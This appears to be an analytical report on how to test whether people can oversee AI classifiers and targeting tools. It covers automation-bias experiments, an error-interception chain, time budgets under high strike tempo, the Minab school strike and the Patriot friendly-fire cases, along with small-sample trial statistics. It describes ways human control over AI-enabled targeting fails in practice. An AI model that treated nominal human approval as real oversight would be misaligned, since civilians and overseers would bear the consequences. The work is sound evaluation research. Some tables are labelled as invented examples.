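The analysts trust the classifier too little in the desert and too much in towns, even though the share of labels they accept over the whole trial (86%) is close to the share it gets right (84%). In the desert, they overturn a fifth of its correct labels and lower accuracy from 90% to 78%. In towns, they accept 80% of its wrong labels. Perhaps they learned to use the classifier over farmland and never noticed that it is less accurate among buildings.

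Snow is the most misleading case. The analysts accept 80% of the labels and the classifier is 80% accurate, but they are no more likely to overturn a wrong label than a right one. They seem to know how often the classifier fails in snow, but not which labels are wrong. A graph of acceptance against accuracy would put snow on the line of perfect calibration, so testers should report c and o alongside the graph.

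### When crews have no choice

According to US guidance, requiring crews to use the system during a trial can spoil all of these measurements, because the trial can't then show when crews would choose to use it. Suppose the test plan requires the labels to stay on the screen throughout the trial. In the field, analysts may turn them off over towns, much as special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first algorithms. Commanders would then have a score for a way of working that the unit no longer uses.

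Porter and Fealing's design avoids the problem by letting people refuse the aid and by varying how serious the consequences of a mistake are. For the drone unit, testers could let analysts turn the labels on and off, record when they do, and ask them why afterwards. They could also vary the stakes, for example by telling analysts that a report will trigger either a second drone pass or a patrol. An analyst who uses the classifier for the drone pass but not for the patrol may have a good sense of its limits.

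When analysts can choose whether to use the labels, they may use them mostly over easy farmland. Results with labels will then look better than results without them, even if the labels contribute nothing. The trial therefore needs some sessions with the labels always on, some with them always off and some in which the analyst chooses. Testers should assign footage to sessions at random.

Testers also need to record what instructions analysts have received from their superiors. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the problem lies with the organisation and not the operator's psychology. Training won't help an analyst who accepts every output because of a standing order.

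### The nine-country experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. It can cause errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice from an algorithm.

Horowitz and Kahn studied how people's background in AI affects their response to its advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds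 to view each picture.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

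The main measure was how often people switched answers after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated this rate for people with different levels of AI background:

| Type of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
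| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with almost no background in AI are wary of it, those with some rely on it too readily, and those with the most are more balanced. This pattern may be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

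However, switching is not the same as automation bias, because people should switch when the advice is right and they were wrong. There is some evidence that AI background also improved judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, counting only switches that either corrected or introduced a mistake.

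Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable people, at the right-hand end of the curve, should be treated with caution. Horowitz and Kahn also measured background rather than assigning it, so something else about experienced people might explain the difference. The result still gives armed forces a reason to check what a short AI course achieves. If the drone unit's course moves analysts from no knowledge to a little, they may accept more labels without getting better at spotting wrong ones. Measuring c and o before and after the course would show whether this happens.

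### Cadets and soldiers

Members of the public may respond to AI differently from people with military training. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 participants from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

The accuracy analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. For trials with wrong advice only, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These figures don't convert directly into c, because some participants had already chosen the same wrong answer before they saw the advice.

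The cadets' stated trust in AI was about the same as the public's (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. A survey of trust alone would not have shown this difference. Cadets also responded more to how the adviser was described, switching in 8.5% of cases when they believed it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they believed it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Relying more on a tested adviser seems sensible, although in the experiment the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others.

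Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, which is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The adjustment for practice scores should help, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability. The cadets also took the test three years later, after AI had become much more familiar, and all came from one institution in one country.

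The two groups appeared equally likely to reject right advice, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The researchers take this as evidence that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. But the analysis seems to count trials in which the right advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was no reason to switch. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice, which makes about 520. The analysis includes 516. If it does count those trials, many of the supposed rejections were agreements, and the figures are a poor measure of aversion.

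In separate work on trust in AI-enabled weapons, the Pentagon started the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes how an Army laboratory collected trust measures for the center from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering events. These settings are closer to military work than an online quiz. The project aims to develop standards for testing calibrated trust. To be useful to the drone unit, a standard would have to link the soldiers' answers to what they did when the system was wrong.

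### Whether "trust" is the right concept

Evaluators could arguably drop the word "trust" altogether. Porter and Fealing start by defining trust as one person's confidence that another will not exploit them. A classifier has no intentions, so they adapt the definition to mean confidence that the system is capable and reliable enough for the task. Under that definition, the word seems to add nothing to a belief about how often the system fails. It may even do harm if it encourages operators to think of software as a loyal colleague.

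Horowitz and Kahn offer a possible alternative, using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Trust comes from knowing a particular actor or from shared experience, whereas confidence can come from rules and benchmarks. On this view, a new analyst who follows the classifier's labels has confidence in the people who built and tested it. An analyst who has used it for a year may have something closer to trust, since they have learned from experience how it behaves.

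Wood keeps the concept, as long as people consider its parts separately. For autonomous and opaque systems in high-stakes settings, Wood proposes that humans initially see themselves as "handlers", like people who work with dogs, rather than "users".

Wood argues that AI systems that adapt to their surroundings with incomplete information will rarely be wholly predictable, and that a list of dos and don'ts can't prepare a soldier for everything they might do. Wood compares the soldier to a dog handler, who can't inspect a dog's reasons but can learn how it behaves, notice when something is wrong and decide when to let it off the lead. Wood argues that the analogy also makes responsibility easier to trace, since the handler answers for what happens when the system is used. The analogy is only a starting point, and Wood hopes that people will eventually work with such systems as collaborators.

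The analogy with dogs has limits that matter for testing. A software update can change a system's behaviour overnight, and the same fault can appear in every copy at once, neither of which happens with dogs. Dogs and people can also read each other's signals to some extent, while the drone analyst may see only a label and a percentage. Calling someone a handler doesn't give them the means to intervene. If the word "collaborator" makes operators assume that the software shares their goals, it could encourage the over-trust that testers are trying to detect.

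Still, the idea suggests a stricter test than a general course on AI. Handlers and dogs train together, and a good handler and an unfamiliar dog are not yet a good team. If the drone unit followed this example, it would approve each analyst to work with a particular version of the classifier, based on the analyst's c and o with that version in the terrain where they will use it.

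## Testing whether a person can catch and stop an error in time

An analyst who can tell that a label is wrong still has to stop the report before anyone acts on it. Armed forces accept many systems on the understanding that a person will step in when the system makes a mistake, but Helmer complained in Seoul that testers seldom check whether the person can. Helmer and colleagues add that tests with people usually come late in development, when a design is hard to change. A programme may therefore build everything else around this safeguard before discovering that it doesn't work.

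### The intervention chain

Suppose the drone analyst has ten seconds to cancel each report. Before the analyst can stop a wrong report, something on the screen has to reveal the error, and the analyst has to notice it. The analyst then needs information from a source other than the classifier to judge the report, enough time to decide, and the authority to act. The cancel command also has to work.

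To find out where this breaks down, testers can seed 200 wrong reports over many shifts and follow each one through the steps. They let analysts finish judging a report even after it has gone out, so that a slow judgement doesn't count as a wrong one. The results might look like this:

| Step | How to measure it | Errors that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is visible | An expert with unlimited time can find it on the analyst's screens | 180 of 200 | 90% |
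| The analyst notices | The analyst zooms in, queries the report or voices a doubt | 144 of 180 | 80% |
| The analyst judges correctly | The analyst calls the report wrong and cites evidence other than the label | 126 of 144 | 87.5% |
| There is enough time | The analyst decides within ten seconds | 105 of 126 | 83% |
| The analyst has authority | The analyst cancels without waiting for permission | 100 of 105 | 95% |
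| The stop command works | The report never reaches the unit | 98 of 100 | 98% |

The analyst stops 98 of the 200 errors, or 49%, even though every step succeeds at least 80% of the time. The shares multiply, because each one covers only the errors that got through all the steps above it:

P(stop) = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.875 × 0.833 × 0.952 × 0.98 = 0.49

If stopping an error took six steps and each step succeeded 90% of the time, a person would stop about 53% of errors. To stop 90% of errors, each step would have to succeed more than 98% of the time.

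The 49% is the correction rate, *c*, for this way of working, and testers can also use the steps to see what to repair. A perfect cancel button would raise the rate only to 50%. If analysts noticed every visible error, it would rise to 61%, provided the later steps went as well as before. They might not, because an analyst who queries more reports has less time for each. Testers also have to count the correct reports that analysts cancel.

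Measuring noticing in a quiet room and the cancel button in a workshop, then multiplying the results, can mislead when several steps get worse at once. Suppose analysts notice 95% of visible errors on quiet shifts and decide in time on 95% of those, but both figures drop to 50% on busy shifts. They complete both steps for about 90% of visible errors on quiet shifts and 25% on busy ones. Multiplying the average rates for the two steps gives about 53%, which is far from the rate on either kind of shift.

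### Information, authority and the stop command

Some errors appear only across many cases. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) describes a benchmark on which language models recommended escalation more often to the United States or the United Kingdom than to China, Russia or India. An officer who reads one recommendation can't see that pattern, so checking each recommendation won't correct it.

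People can catch other errors only by checking a source the system did not use. If the classifier relies on an old map, checking its output against the same map will not reveal the error. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the Maven targeting platform used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. An approver who read only the justification would have no independent check on the ranking. Testers can include cases where the system's source is wrong and another available source is right, then record how often people open the other source.

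Adding a second analyst helps less when both are likely to miss the same errors. If two analysts each stop 49% of errors and their failures are independent, together they stop 74%. But both use the same screens, so neither can catch the 10% of errors that the screens don't reveal, and the total falls to 71% even if their failures are otherwise independent. If the second analyst mostly defers to the first, the gain may be close to zero.

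It is hard to test in a calm trial whether analysts can use the authority to cancel that a procedure gives them. Testers could add pressure by having a commander wait on the radio for the report, or by making a cancellation delay the whole mission. If analysts cancel freely when nobody is listening but ask permission when a colonel is, they have less authority in practice than the procedure gives them.

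Engineers should send the stop command over a jammed or broken link and measure how long it takes to work. They also need to identify the moment after which nobody can undo the action. An analyst can retract a report until somebody fires based on it, and some weapons can't be recalled after launch.

### The time budget

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the same period. Maven's share is less certain, because Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that it generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates that day.

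War on the Rocks cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and O'Connor gives the same total for the first month. Project Maven says that the program has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 in one day, and intelligence officials aim to use it to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour.

Dividing the available time by the number of decisions gives each approver's time budget:

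Seconds per decision = approvers on duty × 3,600 / decisions per hour

| Tempo | One approver on duty | Twenty on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 253 seconds | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in 24 hours | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Staffing figures are not public, so nobody can infer from these rates how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. Several people may have examined each one, and planners may have prepared many of them long before the war. The table does show how many approvers would be needed to check every target. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets a day would need seven approvers on duty around the clock, or at least 21 people in eight-hour shifts. A rate of 1,000 an hour would need 167 on duty at once.

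Even these numbers are too low, because work doesn't arrive evenly. Suppose one approver receives 1,000 targets a day at random moments. In the simplest queueing model, where checking times also vary randomly, the average wait before a check begins is:

wait = b × s / (1 − b)

Here *s* is the average length of a check and *b* is the share of the time that the approver is busy. If checks take 60 seconds, the approver is busy 69% of the time and a target waits a little over two minutes. At 80 seconds, those figures rise to 93% and almost 17 minutes. Checking each target for 20 seconds longer would create a large backlog, so a commander who wants results would have an obvious reason to discourage it.

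To measure how much time matters, testers could give analysts comparable sets of cases, allow 4, 70 or 600 seconds per case, and calculate *c* and the wrongful override rate, *o*, at each time limit. If analysts catch almost nothing in four seconds, approval at that speed puts a person's name on the decision but gives hardly any protection against errors. If they do as well in 70 seconds as in 600, the unit should probably spend its money on better information instead of more approvers.

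### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its investigation, which it said was still under way, so most of what the public has heard about AI's role comes from unnamed officials.

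Central Command used Maven in the campaign, but published reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays their account, adds that Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. Former military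 officials had earlier blamed people, not AI, for feeding Maven stale data.

The school's site had once been part of a military compound. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. The military also has an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

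If these accounts are right, an approver with full authority and a working stop command could still have missed the error, because the database didn't show it. More time might have helped if the approver had used it to check other sources, such as the school's own website, but more time with the same database would hardly have helped. Testers could have planted obsolete records in an exercise's target list and watched who caught them. This would also have shown whether staff were relying on a warning that the software wasn't designed to give.

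Some targeting experts hope that software can compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 80% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones. It would raise 54 flags, four of them justified. One approver working through a day's targets would then have nearly 27 minutes for each flag, instead of 86 seconds for every target. But nobody would look closely at the other 946 targets, one of which is wrong. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly built new tools to re-examine intelligence, and they need the same test with planted records.

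### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a highly automated system that shoots down both missiles and aircraft. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

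Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew would have seemed to be its target. The aircraft's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. The Register (2004) reports that the British account also blamed inexperienced US troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. According to Aviation Week, US Central Command said that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within its procedures and rules of engagement. The British and US findings are compatible, so a test that checked only whether the crew followed procedure would have passed them.

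The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's wartime performance. According to SpaceNews, the Board concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The Board also criticised poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

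Training had made the operators' job harder. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot's tactical control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied. Ballistic missiles leave operators little time to question the system, so training for them probably rewards quick agreement with it. Of the 11 targets Patriots appear to have shot down in the war, nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

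John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, wrote about Patriot's automation in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Its publisher, the think tank CNAS (2017), attributes the Patriot shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Given how Patriot's officers had trained, an operator's formal right to intervene is weak evidence of control unless testers also examine the training. Freedburg (2017) describes a related problem in Patriot, Tesla cars and Airbus jets, where people could not switch quickly enough from watching the machine to directing it.

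Earlier tests may have caught the identification problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The failure seems to have been partly that people did not act sufficiently on what they already knew.

A more complete test would have used ordinary crews, with their usual training, and many friendly aircraft overhead. Some aircraft would have had broken identification systems, and the software would have mistaken one of them for an incoming missile. Testers would also have had to include real missile attacks, because a crew that always holds fire would never shoot down a friendly aircraft but might not survive the first attack. They would then have measured how often crews spared friendly aircraft and how often they stopped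 missiles. A crew trained only on ballistic missiles might do very well at stopping missiles and badly at sparing friendly aircraft.

### Legal reviews and human judgement

Long-standing US policy requires legal reviews of new systems to establish that forces can use them lawfully. The audience in Seoul wanted to learn, among other things, how testing contributes to these reviews. Callahan, who works for the AI company Scale AI, argues that testing gives lawyers a practical method. They can ask whether a specific system, in a specific context, does its task in line with legal obligations, which is easier to answer than whether AI is trustworthy.

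The obligations include distinction, which means telling combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. If a lawyer approves the drone classifier on the assumption that the analyst will catch civilian vehicles, the intervention trial tests that assumption. In the invented results, 102 of 200 wrong reports reached the unit. The law doesn't set an acceptable percentage, but the lawyer could use the results to limit reports per hour, exclude terrain where analysts did badly, or require approval before a report goes out.

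Callahan gives the example of identical pickup trucks that both civilians and irregular fighters use, and wants developers to test the AI on thousands of such ambiguous cases. These tests are useful, but if every truck looks the same on the analyst's screen, the chain fails at its first step and the analyst can't correct the AI's error. The lawyer would then need evidence about another source of information, such as a ground patrol, or a rule against using the classifier in those cases.

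Proportionality is harder to test because commanders must weigh the expected military advantage of an attack against the expected harm to civilians, and Callahan accepts that an accuracy score can't capture this. He proposes testing whether an AI planning tool offers less harmful options, such as a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, and whether it recommends against a strike when the harm would be excessive. These tests cover only the tool's advice, so a separate trial would have to show whether commanders read the alternatives or simply take the first option listed.

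The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't specify how many seconds a person must have or how many errors they must catch, and the right level may differ between a planned strike and defence against a missile about to hit a ship. Intervention tests can show what judgement was possible, including what people knew, how long they had and whether they could refuse, but it is for officials to decide whether that was appropriate. A trial that tests only the veto would also miss any judgement a commander exercised before the mission.

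### Whether speed empties human oversight

In September 2026, five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university testified at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The person who approves a decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine.

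One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the same worry in older weapons, using the Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of three airliners as cases. It questions whether putting an operator at the controls amounts to human control.

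Callahan is more optimistic and regards testing as the main way to determine where and how human oversight must apply. His employer builds AI benchmarks, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest. If someone objects that people can't catch errors at a given speed, testers can run a trial at that speed to find out.

Such a trial might well prove the critics right. At 3.6 seconds per decision, an approver probably could not open a second source, let alone read it. If it does prove them right, the force could add approvers, slow down or stop claiming that a person checks each target. Slowing down also has risks, since a mobile missile launcher may move or fire while an approver is reading.

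A unit may pass the trial at 50 decisions an hour and then be ordered to make 500. The officials' account of Minab, if accurate, describes this kind of pressure. Developers could make the software hold back new reports when the queue exceeds what the trial showed the unit could handle. A commander under attack may still have good reasons to lift that limit, so testers should also run the trial at the faster rate and tell the commander beforehand how many more errors to expect.

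## Designing a trial with few operators

Before a commander speeds up the work, testers need to estimate how many more errors will get past the analysts, but they usually have few analysts to measure. Developers can run a classifier on 10,000 images overnight, whereas Helmer and colleagues expect trials with people to have tens of participants at best for most systems. The drone unit might get twenty. Several methods can extract more information from a group that small, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold.

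### What twenty operators can show

Suppose 20 analysts each see one seeded error and 16 catch it. The estimated correction rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true rates that fit the result) is 58% to 92% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. If the classifier correctly labels 80% of 10,000 independent images, the margin of error is ±0.8 percentage points.

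For larger samples, a simpler formula is accurate enough. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of independent trials:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials. At one error per analyst, the unit would need 10,000 analysts to match the precision of the classifier's score.

A small test without failures also doesn't prove that a command is reliable. A stop command that fails 10% of the time will still work 30 times in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Thirty trials without a failure are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate just under 10%. The upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a command fails less than 1% of the time.

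### Repeated trials by the same people

The obvious remedy is to give each analyst more errors to catch. If 20 analysts see 50 each, the unit has 1,000 results, but they aren't independent. An analyst with sharp eyes will do well on most of the 50, and one who trusts the classifier too much will do badly on most of them. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ ("rho"), which is 0 if results from one person are no more alike than results from different people and 1 if they are all the same. With *k* operators and *m* trials each, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision is:

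n(effective) = k × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 trials provide as much information as 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170, independent trials. If ρ is 0.3, they provide only as much as 64. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that analysts differ considerably. With an average correction rate of 80%, their true rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Margin on a rate of 80% |
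|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 170 | ±6.0 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 | ±5.6 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 294 | ±4.6 points |

Having the same 20 people do ten times as many trials barely narrows the margin of error. However many trials they do, the results can never be equivalent to more than k / ρ independent trials, which here is 200. The unit would narrow the margin more by borrowing 20 more analysts and halving everyone's workload.

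The video clips can cause the same problem. If all 20 analysts see the same 50 clips, and results on the same clip also have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 trials give only as much information as about 128 independent ones. Showing each analyst different clips raises that to 170, but then someone has to verify 1,000 clips. Developers should also check whether their 10,000 images are independent. If the images are frames from 100 flights, with a correlation of 0.1 within each flight, they are equivalent to about 920 independent images, and the margin of error is ±2.6 points.

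### Human-only, AI-only and team arms

A trial needs three sets of results, or arms, to compare the team with the analyst alone and the classifier alone. The classifier's arm takes little extra work, because testers can record the labels it would have shown while analysts work without seeing them. This gives testers separate scores for the analysts and the classifier on the same clips.

Analysts in the human-only arm should have their usual tools and the same time limit and briefing as those using the classifier. If they lose the map and zoom function they normally use, the trial will make the classifier look better than it is. A programme that can afford another arm might test two analysts working together without the classifier, since the money for the software could have paid for a second person.

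Dividing a small group of operators between arms makes the estimate even less precise. Suppose 20 analysts do 50 trials each and score around 80%, and the correlation between trials by the same analyst is 0.1. If ten work with the classifier and ten without, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about ±13 points, so the trial might well not detect a ten-point improvement.

### Crossover designs and learning effects

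In a crossover design, every analyst works both with and without the classifier. If the same 20 analysts do 25 trials in each condition, the margin on the difference falls to about ±5 points. Each analyst's general skill affects both of their scores and cancels out of the difference, provided the classifier helps everyone by about the same amount.

The catch is that people learn between sessions. Suppose the classifier really adds 4 points and practice adds 6 points to the second session. Half the analysts start alone and half start with the classifier:

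| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Alone: 70% | With classifier: 80% |
| Group 2 | With classifier: 74% | Alone: 76% |

If testers had used only group 1, they would have credited the classifier with a 10-point improvement. Across both groups, analysts average 77% with the classifier and 73% without it, so the correct figure is 4 points.

Reversing the order for half the group works only if the first session affects both groups equally. If using the classifier makes analysts search less carefully, group 2 may score 70% alone instead of 76%. That lowers the average without the classifier to 70% and inflates the apparent benefit to 7 points. A break between sessions may help, but people will still remember the next day how the system behaved.

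Testers could instead show or hide the label at random for each clip, but habits still carry over from one clip to the next. The analyst also sees labels only half the time, so any over-reliance may grow more slowly than in the field. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that this design gives biased results when users grow more trusting, tire of alerts or learn when to rely on the algorithm. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, more than half medical, only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes through repeated use.

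They separate four effects that such trials tend to mix together:

| Effect | Comparison for the drone unit |
|---|---|
| Global | Analysts who have always had the classifier against analysts who have never had it |
| Immediate | Analysts using it for the first time against analysts who have never had it |
| Habituation | Analysts who have always had it against analysts using it for the first time |
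| Skilling | Analysts who have just lost it against analysts who have never had it |

The global effect is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. If the classifier adds 10 points on the first day but habituation later takes away 7, a one-day trial will measure a gain of 10 points, while the unit will end up with a gain of 3. The skilling effect matters when an enemy jams the link and analysts have to work without the classifier.

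Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four. Some people have the algorithm throughout, some never have it, some start using it at different times and others stop at different times. The design relies on the algorithm staying the same during the trial and on users not affecting one another, and the second assumption is doubtful for a crew in one room. It also needs many participants. If the drone unit spread 20 analysts over eight schedules, it would have two or three on each, and one unusual analyst could swing the result. Wang and Baiocchi find that removing the bias can make the estimates less precise, so a small unit may have to settle for measuring only the global effect over several weeks.

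### Mixed-effects models

Real trials rarely produce neat tables. One analyst goes home sick, another gets harder clips, and two sessions lose their video link. A mixed-effects model can analyse such data while allowing for differences between people and between clips. For the drone unit, it might be:

log-odds(correct) = b₀ + b₁ × classifier + b₂ × session + operator + clip

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln[p / (1 − p)]. "Classifier" is 1 when the label is on the screen and 0 when it isn't, so b₁ measures the classifier's effect, and b₂ measures the effect of practice. "Operator" and "clip" adjust for each analyst and each piece of footage, and testers usually assume that each set of adjustments follows a bell curve. They can also add a term that lets the classifier's effect vary between analysts.

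The statistical model gives a realistic margin of error, but it can't make up for having few operators. If testers estimate from 20 analysts that the standard deviation between analysts is 13 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 19, even if they knew each analyst's true score exactly. With eight analysts, the range would be 9 to 26. The model also can't correct for a "golden crew", whose members are more skilled than typical operators.

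### Evidence from earlier tests

Testers can also combine new results with data from earlier trials. Suppose analysts caught 40 of 50 seeded errors in a developmental test and 16 of 20 in the new trial. Combining the results gives 56 of 70, which is still 80%, but narrows the interval from 58–92% for the new trial alone to 69–88%.

Pooling the two trials is only fair if they measured the same thing. The earlier one may have used an older classifier, an easier landscape or better analysts. If the new analysts had caught only 12 of 20, the pooled figure would be 74%, which would hide most of a real fall from 80% to 60%. A common compromise is to discount the earlier evidence, for example by counting each earlier observation as half an observation. For the original figures, this gives an interval of 66–89%. The size of the discount is a matter of judgement, so testers should choose it before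 seeing the new results and also report the new trial separately.

### Hard and misleading cases

A random sample of footage wastes much of the analysts' time on easy clips. If the classifier is convincingly wrong on 2% of clips, testers would need about 1,000 random clips to collect 20 of these errors. Testers can make better use of a small trial by deliberately including clips with these errors.

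Joint activity testing, which Dane Morey, Michael Rayo, David Woods and others have worked on, applies this idea to people and machines together. Testers choose cases ranging from those where the AI helps most to those where it misleads most, and plot the team's results across this range on a joint performance graph. The graph can also show brittleness, which is how sharply results collapse when conditions exceed what the team can handle. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of approaches to designing human-machine teams, calls the work promising but not yet definitive.

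For the drone unit, invented results might look like this:

| Classifier's label | Share of clips in the field | Analyst alone | Analyst with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with high confidence | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Right, with low confidence | 20% | 75% | 80% |
| Wrong in an obvious way | 8% | 85% | 80% |
| Wrong in a convincing way | 2% | 70% | 35% |

If the trial uses equal numbers of each kind of clip, analysts average 77.5% alone and 72.5% with the classifier, so the classifier seems to do harm. Weighting the results by how often each kind occurs in the field, as in the earlier example of the poor video link, gives averages of 79% and 90%. But an enemy who learns to produce the clips in the last row could halve the analysts' accuracy.

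The weights usually come from the classifier's own test data, and they will be wrong if conditions in the field differ from those in the data. Testers can select only the misleading cases they know about, which is another reason to use an opposing team.

### Live, virtual and simulated operators

A live exercise with real drones and vehicles is realistic but slow. In a virtual simulation, real analysts watch artificial footage, and testers can repeat the same ambush for every analyst and jam the link at the same second. A unit could run most of its cases in simulation and stage a few of them live as a check. If analysts catch 85% of errors in the simulator but 60% in the field, the simulator's footage is probably too clean or its consequences too unrealistic. With only a few live cases, though, even a gap that large could be due to chance.

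Replacing the analysts with simulated operators, like the stand-ins in the minefield study, would remove the shortage, because testers can run the simulations as often as they like. Helmer and colleagues call effective modelling and simulation highly desirable but say that nobody can yet do it in a validated way.

Simulated operators can make a result look more precise without adding any information about real ones. For example, testers might program a simulated analyst to catch 80% of errors because 16 of 20 real analysts caught the error in a trial. After 10,000 runs the margin of error is ±0.8 points, but the real analysts' rate could still be anywhere from 58% to 92%, because the extra runs only repeat the testers' assumption of 80%.

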